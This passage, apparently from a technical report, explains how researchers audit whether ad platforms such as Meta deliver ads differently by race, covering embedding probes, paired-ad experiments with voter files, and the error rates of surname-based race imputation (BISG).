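Even if a probe can recover race well from a platform's embeddings, the delivery model might not use race. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a demonstration with coloured images of handwritten digits. Researchers trained a model to stop using colour to recognise the digits, but colour remained fully recoverable from the model's internal representation.

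The probe may also have detected something other than race. A race probe would reach an AUC of 0.75 on an embedding that recorded only the interest from the earlier music example.

A system's output gives slightly more direct evidence than its embeddings of whether the system uses an attribute. In *Gender In Gender Out*, Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022) tried to predict people's gender, age, occupation and location using only the lists of films or musicians that a recommender gave them. They found a weak but consistent signal, even when the recommender had not received the attribute. They did not test race, and differences in taste would be enough to produce the signal.

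A more direct test is to remove race from the embedding and see how the predictions change. A linear probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, u, scaled to length one. If e is a user's embedding and ē is the average embedding, the analyst computes

e′ = e − [(e − ē) · u] u

This gives everyone the same position along the probe's direction and leaves the rest of the embedding alone. The analyst then runs the unchanged click model on e′.

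Consider again the two users from the earlier example, at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), and suppose that only the first number reveals race. Removing the information about race means replacing both users' first numbers with their average, 0.55.

| | First user, before → after | Second user, before → after | Difference, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad at (2, −1) | 1.7 → 1.0 | −0.4 → 0.3 | 2.1 → 0.7 |
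| Ad at (0, 3) | 0.3 → 0.3 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 2.1 → 2.1 |

Before the removal, the users' scores differed by the same amount for both ads, so no one could have told from the scores alone which ad's scores depended on the first number.

With real data, the analyst would compare the average predictions for Black and White users on each ad, and repeat the test with random directions to learn how much removing any direction changes the predictions. The analyst could also rerun logged auctions with the new predictions to see how many ads would go to different people.

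If nothing changes, information about race may still be reaching the click model. Other directions in the embedding can carry it, so the analyst has to train a new probe on e′, remove what it finds, and repeat until new probes fail. The model may also receive race-related information from outside the embedding, such as location or a person's most recent actions.

If the racial gap does shrink, the cause may still be interests. In the music example, the direction that predicts race is the interest itself, so removing it would bring every prediction to 1.5% and eliminate the gap, even though the model never responded to race. The test shows that the model uses something correlated with race, but separating the effect of race from that of interests still requires the comparisons within each race described earlier.

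The analyst also needs to check the predictions, because a more neutral embedding may not produce more neutral results. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of requests for recommendations that differed only in a stated gender, age or race. They measured how much the change affected the model's internal state and how much it affected the recommended list. The two effects were only weakly correlated, rarely above 0.22. When they adjusted the models' activations to shrink the internal difference by up to eight times, the lists differed more in every condition they tested. An ad model differs in that it has to infer race from behaviour, but the same mismatch could occur there.

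### Training the attribute out

A platform that wanted embeddings without race could try to keep it out during training. In adversarial removal, a second network, the adversary, tries to predict the attribute from the embedding while the main model learns its usual task. Resheff and colleagues update each user's vector p by

p ← p − α [∂L_rec/∂p − λ ∂L_attr/∂p]

where L_rec is the recommender's error, L_attr is the adversary's error and α sets the size of each step. The minus sign before λ pushes the vector towards values that make the adversary's error larger. With λ at zero this is ordinary training, and a larger λ puts more weight on hiding the attribute.

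With vectors of 10 numbers and λ at 0.1, gender and age predictions were no more accurate than always guessing the largest group. Recommendations became only slightly worse: the film that a person watched next appeared in the top ten 2.88% of the time, down from 3.05%. With vectors of 20 numbers, the same setting cut this rate by almost a third, from 3.00% to 2.04%.

Those gender results overstate the success, because accuracy is a poor measure when one group is much larger than the other. With 71.7% men, always guessing "man" is right 71.7% of the time. A probe with an AUC of 0.65 and bell-shaped scores would be right only about 72.1% of the time, so accuracy near the level of guessing can hide a good deal of remaining information about gender.

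Larger values of λ backfired. With vectors of 50 numbers and λ at 1, a probe predicted gender correctly 86% of the time, compared with 77.8% before any removal. Resheff and colleagues suspected that the training had become unstable.

*RAID* reports the same reversal on the larger music dataset. After adversarial training, *RAID* trained new probes to predict gender from the finished embeddings and measured the probes' balanced accuracy.

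| Type of recommender | Before removal | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 71.2% | 50.5% |
| Neural network | 71.6% | 98.2% |
| Graph network | 73.1% | 77.9% |

One possible explanation is that training only has to make the embedding defeat one particular adversary. It can do this by moving men and women to the wrong sides of that adversary's dividing line, but a probe that learns a new line can then separate them as easily as before. Resheff and colleagues cite a similar 2018 finding by Elazar and Goldberg that adversarial training on text appeared to eliminate demographic information, but different classifiers could still extract it.

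*RAID* proposes a defence that moves each group's embeddings towards a common distribution, without using an adversary, so that there is less difference for any probe to find. On film ratings, eight other types of classifier then recovered gender with a balanced accuracy of at most 53%. Averaged over the datasets, the held-out item appeared among the top recommendations 6% less often than with no defence, compared with 15% less often for adversarial training. But in the larger music dataset, a fresh probe recovered gender from the graph network's embeddings 64% of the time.

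Both methods require training data labelled with the attribute. Meta gets gender from its users. For race, a platform would have to rely on the minority of users whose race it knows, or train on inferred race. Training on BISG labels would mainly remove information that distinguishes people with different labels. It could leave in the behaviour that distinguishes a Black user whom BISG labels White from the White users who share that label.

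## Checking from outside whether delivery differs by race

People without access to Meta's embeddings can't run a probe, but anyone can open an advertiser account, buy ads and see how Meta delivers them. Meta's reports to advertisers break down an ad's viewers by age, gender and location but not by race, so an auditor has to choose an audience in which location reveals race.

### Running a paired-ads audit

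Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) give the fullest account of the method in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. They suspected that Meta showed Black users ads for for-profit colleges more often than ads for public colleges. To test this, they bought one ad of each kind and ran the two together.

The audience comes from North Carolina's voter file, a public list of registered voters with their names, addresses and self-reported race. The auditor picks equal numbers of Black and White voters, 15,000 of each in the college study, and uploads the list to Meta's Custom Audiences. This tool finds the accounts of the people on the list, and only those people can see the ads.

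The auditor takes the two groups from different parts of the state. Meta reports how many people saw an ad in each media market, a group of counties that receive similar television stations. If every Black voter on the list lives around Raleigh and every White voter around Charlotte, the auditor can count viewers in Raleigh as Black and viewers in Charlotte as White, and ignore viewers elsewhere. Whether Raleigh as a whole has more Black residents than Charlotte doesn't matter. Because voters report their own race, the result avoids the errors that inferred labels would add.

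Region might affect delivery for reasons unrelated to race, so the auditor repeats the experiment with the regions swapped. Suppose the true share of Black viewers is four points higher for one college's ad than for another's, and the first college is also better known around Raleigh, which adds three points to the share of its ad's viewers who live there. The measured skew is seven points when the Black voters are in Raleigh and one point when the White voters are. Averaging the two gives the correct figure of four points.

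Both ads run for the same 24 hours with the same objective and the same budget, which was $50 per ad in the college study. The auditor then computes the skew, D, and a test statistic, Z:

D = s₁ − s₂

Z = D / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the Black shares of each ad's viewers, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of viewers, and s is the Black share of both ads' viewers combined. In one experiment, 52% of viewers of an ad for DeVry University were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State University. If each ad had reached 1,500 people, the minimum in the study, Z would be 4.4. Imana and colleagues counted any Z above 1.64 as significant, which would happen by chance one time in twenty if there were no skew. With 1,500 viewers per ad, a measured skew of three points just reaches that threshold, so an audit of this size would miss a true skew of three points about half the time.

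### What pairing controls for

An auditor can learn very little from a single ad. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran a generic ad for google.com to an audience that was half Black and half White, and about 72% of the people who saw it were Black. Black voters on the list may have been more likely to have a Facebook account or to be online that day, or other advertisers may have been bidding less to reach them. The paper introduced the use of paired ads. If two ads run at the same time to the same people, any of these factors would affect both in much the same way. When the share of viewers who are Black differs between the two ads, the cause has to involve something that differs between the ads.

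The control is slightly weaker than it looks, because one ad can have a higher total value than another for every user. Suppose the best rival ads have a total value of 0.12 in auctions for White users and 0.10 in auctions for Black users. If two ads are worth 0.13 and 0.11 for every user, the first reaches both groups and the second reaches only Black users. The racial makeup of the two ads' audiences would then differ greatly, even though the platform's predictions for each ad were the same for both races.

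Ali and colleagues observed a related effect for gender when they ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The share of viewers who were men fell from more than 55% at the lowest budgets to less than 45% at the highest. Paired ads have the same budget, which removes that cause, but one ad may still have higher predicted click rates with all groups. A large difference in the two ads' price per impression would be a warning sign of this.

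Pairing ads also doesn't control for any real difference in who wants what each ad offers. Much of the work since 2019 has tried to reduce that difference.

### Music, jobs and houses

Ali and colleagues began with ads that were likely to interest Black and White users differently. They advertised three lists of the year's best albums (general, country and hip-hop) to the same audience of Black and White voters. White users made up 45% of those who saw the ad for the general list, 80% for the country list and 13% for the hip-hop list.

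The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, using five images for each. In total, the lumber industry ads reached an audience that was more than 70% White, while the taxi driver ads reached one that was 75% Black. These are the study's best-known results on race, but they could reflect differences between regions. To get the largest possible audience, the researchers took all the White voters from one set of media markets and all the Black voters from another, and they did not repeat the test with the regions swapped. If people around Charlotte were more interested in driving taxis than people around Raleigh, the result would look like a racial difference.

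The researchers did run each housing ad to both versions of the audience. The Black share of viewers still ranged from 51% for ads for cheap houses to more than 72% for ads for luxury rentals. Price alone can't explain this pattern. Whether the home was for rent or for sale may have mattered more.

A platform could produce such differences by showing an ad to everyone at first and then showing it more to the groups that click on it. To test whether Facebook did this, Ali and colleagues took five images likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made them 98% transparent. Each image looked like a blank white square on Facebook, but software could still read the original picture in the file. Men made up about 43% of the people who saw the invisible "male" images and 39% of those who saw the "female" ones. In a repeat test aimed at all US users, the figures were about 58%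 and 44%. The invisible images reached almost the same mix of men and women as the visible versions.

Viewers couldn't see the pictures, so software must have analyzed the images and steered the ads towards the people it predicted would respond. Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers swapped the images of two running ads, the gender mix of their viewers reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked. Both tests measured only gender. A similar mechanism probably operates for race, but an auditor would need to repeat the invisible-image test on a region-coded audience to show it.

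### Pairing equivalent opportunities

An employer may legally prefer qualified people, so a platform could defend the difference in delivery between lumber and taxi ads by saying it matched jobs to people's experience. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) ruled out this defence by pairing jobs that require similar qualifications at companies whose workforces differ. For example, Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. The paper also paired software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealership and a jeweller.

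The researchers ran each pair of ads three times on each platform. On Facebook, all nine runs showed a significant gender skew in the same direction as the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one run did, and it was barely significant. The study did not measure race, but it matters for audits of race because it shows that the method doesn't find skew everywhere.

The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of equal delivery than it may appear. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers used region coding by county to infer it. But LinkedIn withheld the location of 31% to 44% of impressions in the runs for which they give a breakdown. In one of these runs, women accounted for 49% of the Domino's impressions with a known gender and 54% of the Instacart ones. The difference was in the direction the researchers had predicted, but with only 900 such impressions across the two ads,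 it would have had to reach about 6.5 points to be statistically significant.

On Facebook, the researchers also ran the ads with the goal of reaching as many people as possible instead of people likely to apply. The gap narrowed for all three kinds of job but was still significant in seven of nine runs. An advertiser therefore can't prevent skew just by not asking for clicks or applications.

The 2024 college study applied the same idea to race. In the United States, Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Imana and colleagues chose colleges that were not very selective and offered part-time degrees online, so that neither grades nor distance should matter much. They paired Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, with Colorado State, where 7% are, and made two more such pairs. The ads used the same wording apart from the college's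 name and showed a campus or a logo, but no people.

The researchers tested three pairs of ads, running each pair twice with the regions swapped. The for-profit college's ad had the higher Black share in all six runs, and the skew was significant in five. The skew grew when they used images from the colleges' own advertising, which showed a Black face for the for-profit college and a White face for the public one. For Strayer and Colorado State, it rose from 7 to 11 points in the runs they compare. They then tested ads for three universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny, including DeVry. All three ads had a higher Black share than the public college's, and the difference was significant for two.

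Meta delivered these ads between April 2023 and April 2024, around the time it was extending its Variance Reduction System to employment and credit ads. The system does not cover education ads. A lawsuit against Meta later drew on the results.

Two colleges with equal admission standards can still differ in how much they appeal to different people. A Black voter in North Carolina may be more likely to know someone who went to Strayer, or to recognise the name. Imana and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and tried to limit them by avoiding elite colleges and choosing an audience not tied to the colleges' locations. The delivery system can also detect which college an ad is for, even when the wording is neutral. When Ali and colleagues ran ads with a blank image and no text, the link alone changed the gender mix. Men made up 48% of viewers when the ad linked to bodybuilding.com and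 40% when it linked to elle.com.

### Changing only the face

Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, avoided the problem by running ads for a career guide that were identical except for the person pictured. They used 100 stock photographs, balanced by race, gender and age. If Black users were more interested in the guide, that interest would affect all the ads equally.

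The researchers used state as a proxy for race, drawing on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, and ran every ad to both versions of the audience. In the 2019 study, about 10% of ads had gone to people outside the chosen media markets. When whole states were used instead, less than 1% of impressions went to people outside them, so probably few people travelled between the two states and were counted in the wrong racial group. Such errors would usually make the measured skew smaller than the true skew.

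Black users made up 73.8% of the people who saw the photographs of Black people and 56.3% of those who saw the photographs of White people. The difference appeared whatever the age of the person pictured, from children to the elderly.

Because photographs of different people also differ in clothing, lighting and expression, Kaplan and colleagues generated artificial faces with StyleGAN, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic portrait. They produced 50,000 random faces, used another program to label each by apparent race, gender and age, and fitted a regression to find which changes in the network's internal values went with each label. This gave them a direction for each label, much like a probe's direction in an embedding, and they moved along the one for race to change a face's apparent race while keeping most of the picture the same. In ads limited to users under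 45, a Black face raised the Black share of viewers by 23 percentage points, close to the 25 they had found with stock photographs for the same age group.

The researchers also placed the artificial faces on backgrounds for the eleven jobs from the 2019 study. The race of the face had a smaller effect here, 10.5 percentage points on average, but in some cases it was still large. A lumber ad reached an audience that was 55% Black when it showed a Black man's face and 28% Black when it showed a White man's. The researchers had declared these ads to Facebook as employment ads, so the company's targeting restrictions applied. The kind of job still made a clear difference, which supports the 2019 finding without that study's regional weakness.

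This experiment comes closest of all to showing that delivery responds to race itself. With the artificial faces, switching from a White to a Black face roughly tripled the odds that a viewer was Black. Interest in a career guide can't explain the result, because the guide was the same. Most likely, the system predicted more clicks when the person pictured and the viewer were of the same race. To do so, it needed some signal in users' data that distinguishes Black from White users fairly well. That signal could still be a kind of interest, such as a history of responding to posts that show Black people.

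### When Facebook removed the protected fields

None of these experiments changed what data the platform used. Facebook changed it by removing the protected fields from Special Ad Audiences, but Sapiezynski and colleagues found that the tool still reproduced the race of the voters on an advertiser's list.

The researchers used subtraction to measure how much of a voter list was in an audience. Facebook shows advertisers an estimate of how many people an ad could reach each day, and it lets them exclude a list of people. In one example, the estimated reach of an audience fell from 397,000 to 360,000 when the researchers excluded a large list of White voters, so about 37,000 people on the list were in the audience. The list's own estimated reach was 81,000, so the audience contained about 46% of the list's active users.

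Starting from White voters gave the reverse result. The Special Ad audience contained 35.8% of active users on the White list and 10.4% of those on the Black list, compared with 42.0% and 16.9% for the older Lookalike tool. The researchers repeated the test with 20 separate starting lists for each race. Across these lists, the racial difference was slightly smaller with the protected fields removed, so the slightly larger difference in the single comparison reported earlier was probably due to chance.

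In *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, Zang repeated the exercise in January 2020 and January 2021 and again found that both tools produced audiences skewed toward the race of the starting list. He compared each audience with a sample of one million Black and one million White voters. In 2021, the Lookalike audience built from Black voters included about 139,000 of the sampled Black voters and 17,000 of the sampled White voters, so 89% of the overlap was Black. However, Special Ad audiences built from Asian voters no longer included significantly more Asian voters than expected in 2021.

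Zang also varied which Black voters were on the list. When he used only people with typically African American names who lived in majority-Black zip codes, the Black share of the Lookalike overlap rose from 89% to 94%. Restricting the lists by name or zip code also increased the bias of Special Ad audiences, although that tool did not use zip codes. People of the same race therefore differ in their online behaviour in ways that correlate with name and neighbourhood, the two inputs to BISG. This gives reason to doubt the assumption that delivery depends on true race and on nothing else correlated with the BISG label.

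The evidence concerns ad targeting, since both tools determine who may see an ad. It does not show whether the models that choose between ads also group people by race without using the obvious fields. Researchers outside the company cannot delete inputs from those models and rerun an auction to find out.

### Interests or something else

After the 2021 study of gender, a Meta spokesperson told The Intercept that the company's system used many signals to show "people ads they will be most interested in". In response to the college study, Meta called fairness in ads an industry-wide challenge and said it was building technology to make further progress.

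Aleksandra Korolova, a co-author of the 2019, 2021 and 2024 studies, rejects the first answer because outsiders can't disprove it. She told The Intercept that nobody outside Meta can tell whether its algorithms reflect what a person prefers, repeat biases in historical data, or favour clicks over what people intend to do in life. Repeating historical bias is a serious possibility for college ads. For-profit colleges have long targeted Black people with ads, so a model trained on the resulting clicks could predict more interest from Black users just because they saw more of the ads. Korolova argues that Meta should have to prove its explanation.

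She is right that the audits can't distinguish between these explanations, but that also means they don't refute Meta's. Clicks, which Meta's reports also break down by region, offer only a weak test of its explanation. If Black viewers of a public college's ad clicked more often than White viewers, it would be harder to believe that Meta was finding the most interested people. But at a click rate of 2%, an ad with 1,500 viewers gets about 30 clicks, too few for a useful comparison. Even a much larger test would leave out people who didn't see the ad, and the dispute is largely about them.

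Korolova also raises an objection that applies whatever the cause of the skew. She says society has judged some kinds of advertising too important to be shaped by past trends and preferences. For example, withholding ads for homes in White neighbourhoods from Black buyers is illegal even if few Black people have lived there. On this view, an accurate prediction of interest would not justify the skew in college ads.

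The audits establish more about race than a probe could. The face experiments show that information about race reaches the auction and affects who sees an ad, because a system whose data had no connection with race could not have produced those results.

These audits do not show which data cause a difference in delivery, or even rule out a race field. The evidence that there is no such field comes from Meta's own descriptions of its systems. Until August 2020, Facebook offered advertisers the category "African American (US)", which it inferred from behaviour, but the category was a poor guide to race. Zang found that it covered 43% of Black voters on Facebook in North Carolina and 39% of White ones. The interest category "African-American Culture", which advertisers could still use in 2021, was a much better proxy, covering 37% of the Black voters and 8% of the White ones. No audit has shown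 whether delivery used either category.

Neighbourhood is harder to rule out than a hidden race field. Swapping regions removes differences between Florida and North Carolina, but Black and White voters within each state still tend to live in different places. Kaplan and colleagues tried to address part of this by choosing voters so that zip-code poverty rates were the same for both races. Facebook rejected many of the ads, which left only 24 in each version of the experiment. A Black face still raised the Black share of viewers by 8.5 points, but the researchers could not tell how much of the original effect poverty explained. Matching on poverty also leaves other differences between neighbourhoods, so delivery in all these experiments could depend partly on where people live.

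## Labelling an audience by race when race is not recorded

The race audits described above all used voter files from North Carolina or Florida. The only other states whose voter files record race are Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina, according to *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026). An auditor studying how Meta delivers job ads in California can start with a list of names and addresses, but has to infer race. Platforms seldom supply this data, partly because collecting it raises privacy concerns.

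### Estimating race from a surname and an address

BISG combines what a surname suggests about race with what a place of residence suggests:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a race, s is a surname and g is a small area, such as a census block. The sum runs over all races. The Census Bureau publishes P(r | s), the share of people with surname s who are of race r. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) computes P(g | r) as the share of all Americans of race r who live in area g.

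Take someone with the surname Smith. The name list *What are the 5,000 Most Common Last Names in the U.S.?* gives the Smiths as 70.9% White and 23.1% Black. Suppose this Smith lives in a neighbourhood with 2,000 Black and 2,000 White residents, and that the country has 40 million Black and 200 million White people. Leaving out other groups, the calculation is:

| | Surname × area | Product | Share of total |
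|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.231 × 2,000 / 40,000,000 | 0.0000116 | 62% |
| White | 0.709 × 2,000 / 200,000,000 | 0.0000071 | 38% |

The 62% estimate is higher than the Black share of either the Smiths (about a quarter) or the neighbourhood (half). This is correct because both shares are above the national one, where Black people make up a sixth of the two groups, so each raises the estimate. If the same person lived among 400 Black and 3,600 White residents, the estimate would be 15%.

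Many surnames that Black and White Americans share, such as Smith, are weak evidence of race, so BISG depends heavily on neighbourhood to tell these two groups apart. Some other surnames are much more informative. For a person named Diaz in zip code 90403, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* reports an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being White.

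The formula assumes that surname and place are independent given race. Among White people, for example, a surname should be equally common everywhere. This is unlikely to be exactly true. White families in North Carolina probably have British surnames more often, and Italian or Polish ones less often, than White Americans in general. If White people in the first neighbourhood were twice as likely to be named Smith as White people nationally, a Smith there would have a 45% chance of being Black, but BISG would still give 62%. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) addresses this by adding counts of surnames by place from voter files.

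BISG also has little information about rare surnames. The tables in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* cover 156,621 surnames, each held by at least 100 people. According to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026), roughly one in ten Americans has a surname missing from the Census table. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that many of the missing names belong to minorities.

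### From probabilities to labels

Imana and colleagues explain why auditors of ad delivery can't use the probabilities directly, as analysts often can. A lender comparing approval rates could count each applicant like the first Smith as 0.62 of a Black applicant and 0.38 of a White one. But an ad-delivery auditor has to build an audience with a chosen racial mix, so each person must be listed as Black or White, or left out. Meta then reports only totals, so the auditor never learns which of the Smiths saw the ad and can't weight them afterwards. The auditor therefore has to choose a cut-off and label only people whose probability for some race exceeds it.

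Imana and colleagues measured how often such labels are wrong by applying BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters, with the same 0.5 cut-off that Meta uses in its VRS. Of the people labelled Black, 47.3% were White and 3.0% belonged to other groups, a false discovery rate of just over 50%. The label White was more reliable. Of the people who received it, 14.4% were Black and 3.2% belonged to other groups.

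An auditor who used these labels to pick 15,000 "Black" and 15,000 "White" voters would get about 9,600 Black and 19,500 White people. Among the Black and White people in this audience, 33% would be Black and 67% White.

The "Black" labels are wrong so much more often partly because White voters outnumber Black voters. Suppose there are 800 White and 200 Black voters, and BISG labels 15% of the White voters and 60% of the Black voters Black, and the rest White. Then 120 White and 120 Black voters are labelled Black, so half of those labels are wrong, even though 80% of the 1,000 voters are labelled correctly.

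Numbers alone can't explain the errors, however. Everyone labelled Black had an estimated probability of being Black above 0.5, so if the probabilities had been accurate, fewer than half of these labels would have been wrong. With a cut-off of 0.7, fewer than 30% should have been wrong, but 38% of the people labelled Black were White. BISG therefore overestimated how likely these voters were to be Black. An auditor can't estimate the error rate from the probabilities alone and needs to check the labels against true race.

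Other studies report figures that sound much better, but they don't measure the false discovery rate. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports an overall error rate of 15.1% for BISG on Florida voters. An overall error rate can be low despite many mistakes about a minority, as in the example of 1,000 voters. Dasanaike found that a version of BISG with first names correctly labelled 76.0% of Black men and 77.8% of Black women across the six states. These percentages are the share of Black voters who get the right label, whereas the false discovery rate is the share of people with the label who are not Black. Dasanaike also used the racial makeup of registered voters on each block, which an auditor wouldn't have in a state that doesn't record voters' race.

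### Raising the cut-off

A higher cut-off makes the labels more reliable. Imana and colleagues simulated audits of 30,000 people to find biases that an auditor would detect with true race but miss with uncorrected BISG labels. The second column of the table shows how much those biases lowered the rate at which the ad reached Black users. The last column continues the Smith example and shows what share of a neighbourhood must be Black before BISG labels a Smith there Black.

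| Cut-off | Reduction in Black delivery rate that an auditor would miss | Black share of neighbourhood needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% to 15% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 5% to 10% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 5% to 8% | 85% |

The simulations kept the audience at 30,000 whatever the cut-off. In practice, a higher cut-off leaves fewer people to choose from, so the auditor may struggle to find enough. Imana and colleagues note that a higher cut-off excludes people whose names are not strongly correlated with race. For example, a Smith from the half-Black neighbourhood would get a label at 0.5 but not at 0.7.

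The people who remain are also less typical of their groups. At a cut-off of 0.9, BISG labels a Smith White only if less than about 6% of the neighbourhood is Black. Every Smith in the audience would then come from a neighbourhood that was either more than 85% Black or less than 6% Black, so comparing the two groups would partly mean comparing neighbourhoods. Zang found a stronger bias when he restricted his starting lists by name and zip code, so a skew measured with a high cut-off might also be larger than the skew among all Black and White users.

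An auditor could raise the cut-off only for the label "Black", where most of the errors are. This would keep White people from mixed neighbourhoods in the audience but would still leave out many Black people who live in mostly White neighbourhoods.

### Who gets the wrong label

BISG makes systematic errors. *STRATA* cites a 2024 study by Argyle and Barber showing that BISG often mislabels members of racial minorities as White if they live in affluent neighbourhoods. If these people behave differently online from others of their race, delivery could vary with the label, and Imana and colleagues' assumption would be false.

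The best evidence that mislabelled people behave differently concerns voting rather than online activity. Many women take their husband's surname, so BISG can assign a wife her husband's race. Dasanaike studied Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race with the same new surname. The first-name version of BISG labelled 10.9% of them correctly using their current surname and 50.6% using their earlier one.

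These women are also less likely to be registered Democrats. Among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35.4% of those with a White partner were Democrats, compared with 51.9% of those with an Asian partner. Dasanaike couldn't tell whether the partner had influenced the woman's politics or whether women with different politics chose different partners. In either case, the people an auditor mislabels may differ from others of their race.

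Such differences can also undermine attempts to correct for wrong labels. BIRDiE, a statistical method for estimating how racial groups differ when race is unrecorded, assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, place of residence and other recorded traits. Imana and colleagues make a similar assumption about ad delivery. In Dasanaike's data, BIRDiE overstated the Democratic share of Asian women by 7.5 percentage points. It estimated the gap between Asian women and men at 9.4 points, compared with 5.2 using self-reported race.

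Married surnames matter less for audits that compare Black and White users. Among women who shared the surname of a partner of another race, using a maiden name recorded as a middle name raised accuracy by 42.2 points for Hispanic women but 8.5 points for Black women. Black women's surnames are less informative about race. For Black users, the neighbourhood is probably the bigger source of error.

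### Adding first names

First names should help most with groups that surnames separate badly, such as Black and White Americans, who often share surnames but have more distinct first names. The extended method, usually called BIFSG, multiplies each race's term by P(f | r), the share of people of that race who have first name f. If the first Smith has a first name three times as common among Black people as among White people, the probability of being Black rises from 62% to 83%, which passes a cut-off of 0.7.

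The benefit of adding first names depends on having a good list of them. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) tested the method on borrowers and found that adding first names from the standard list gave worse results than plain BISG for Black borrowers, mainly because so many names were missing. Expanding the list from about 92,000 first names to 1.2 million raised the share of Black borrowers the method identified correctly from 61.6% to 76.6%. In April 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau published first names by race for the first time, in tables covering 53,615 names (*Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, 2026).

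*How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* found that machine learning consistently beat BISG at labelling individuals in four states, although the accuracy of every method varied substantially from state to state. Dasanaike and Imai turn names into vectors, which lets them use information from similar names when a name is missing from the tables. They trained their most accurate model on voter files from four Southern states and expect it to lose some of its advantage elsewhere, so an auditor in California would still not know how many labels were wrong.

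### Asking people

Asking people their race avoids this problem but is hard to do on the scale of an audit. Meta and LinkedIn have invited users to report their own race for internal studies, but outside auditors can't use those answers. An auditor could recruit volunteers, but would need 30,000 to get about 2,000 viewers per ad if each ad reaches 6.5% of them.

A small survey might be more useful for checking BISG. If an auditor asked 500 randomly chosen people labelled Black to report their race, and half said they were not Black, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The survey would give an error rate for the place and audience being audited, which Imana and colleagues recommend measuring for each audit. The estimate would still be misleading if the people who answered differed from those who didn't.

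### Using the platform's own labels

Some platforms assign demographic labels themselves. Google Ads labels each user male, female or unknown, using account settings or browsing behaviour. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) studied these labels in *Into the Unknown*, working with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. The Google labels they list do not include race, but their study shows what can happen when an auditor relies on a platform's labels.

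The agency wanted its ads to reach men and women equally. Google optimised one of its campaigns for clicks and another for conversions, which here meant further clicks on the agency's website. Over 31 weeks in 2024, the click campaign consistently favoured men. For six weeks in early 2025, Corpus and Koenecke then divided the budget equally between ads aimed at men and ads aimed at women.

Targeting only men and women would have excluded everyone whose gender Google didn't know. Corpus and Koenecke expected these people to be more likely to be non-binary. They also expected them to be poorer on average, because people with little online activity are harder to label. Google doesn't let advertisers target unknown users alone, so the researchers ran one campaign for men and one for women, and alternated which one included the unknown users. The table gives men's share of impressions among users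 with a known gender.

| | Original campaign | Ads aimed at one gender | Ads aimed at one gender plus unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for clicks | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Optimised for conversions | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

Corpus and Koenecke conclude that including unknown users is a middle ground, with less skew than the original campaign and lower costs than targeting each gender separately. The evidence is stronger for spending than for delivery. In the click campaign, men's share of spending fell from 56.3% to 53.2% when the ads included unknown users, but their share of impressions fell by only 0.3 points, within the margin of error of about 1.4 points.

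These figures leave out the unknown users, whose gender could change the result. Suppose 30% of impressions go to unknown users and men receive 55% of the rest. The overall male share would be 50.5% if 40% of the unknown users were men, and 56.5% if 60% were. Corpus and Koenecke simulated several gender mixes for these users. Their estimates hardly changed when half were men or when the mix matched that of the known users, but the skew towards men increased when 58% were men.

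A high BISG cut-off also leaves people unlabelled, but the auditor can exclude them from the audience. Doing so makes the results easier to interpret, though the audit no longer measures how the platform treats those people.

A platform's labels can also be wrong in a way that exaggerates skew. Suppose Google labels a woman male because her browsing history resembles most men's. If ad delivery uses the same history, she will tend to see the ads that men see, and counting her as a man will make the difference between men and women look larger than it is. The same could happen with race labels inferred from behaviour.

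## Calculating how wrong labels shrink the measured skew

An audit can still measure skew when half the people labelled Black are not Black, but it will underestimate it. If delivery depends on true race, and doesn't vary with the label among people of the same race, a short formula gives the size of the error. In Imana and colleagues' model, wrong labels only hide skew, although the researchers had expected that they could also exaggerate it.

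### The model

Group A, here Black users, is the group that may be at a disadvantage, and group B is White users. The second of the two paired ads is neutral and reaches everyone at the base delivery rate, R. The first ad reaches members of A at the rate R·S and everyone else at R·(2 − S).

The skew parameter S lies between 0 and 2. At S = 1 there is no skew, and below 1 the first ad reaches too few members of A. With R = 6.5% and S = 0.87, the first ad reaches 5.655% of Black users and 7.345% of everyone else. "Everyone else" includes people who are neither Black nor White, whom the model treats as White.

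Suppose first that the auditor knows everyone's true race and targets equal numbers of Black and White people. The Black share of the first ad's viewers is then

S / (S + 2 − S) = S/2

and the Black share of the second ad's viewers is 1/2. The true skew is the difference, (1 − S)/2, which is 6.5 percentage points when S is 0.87. A positive figure here means that the first ad reached too few Black users.

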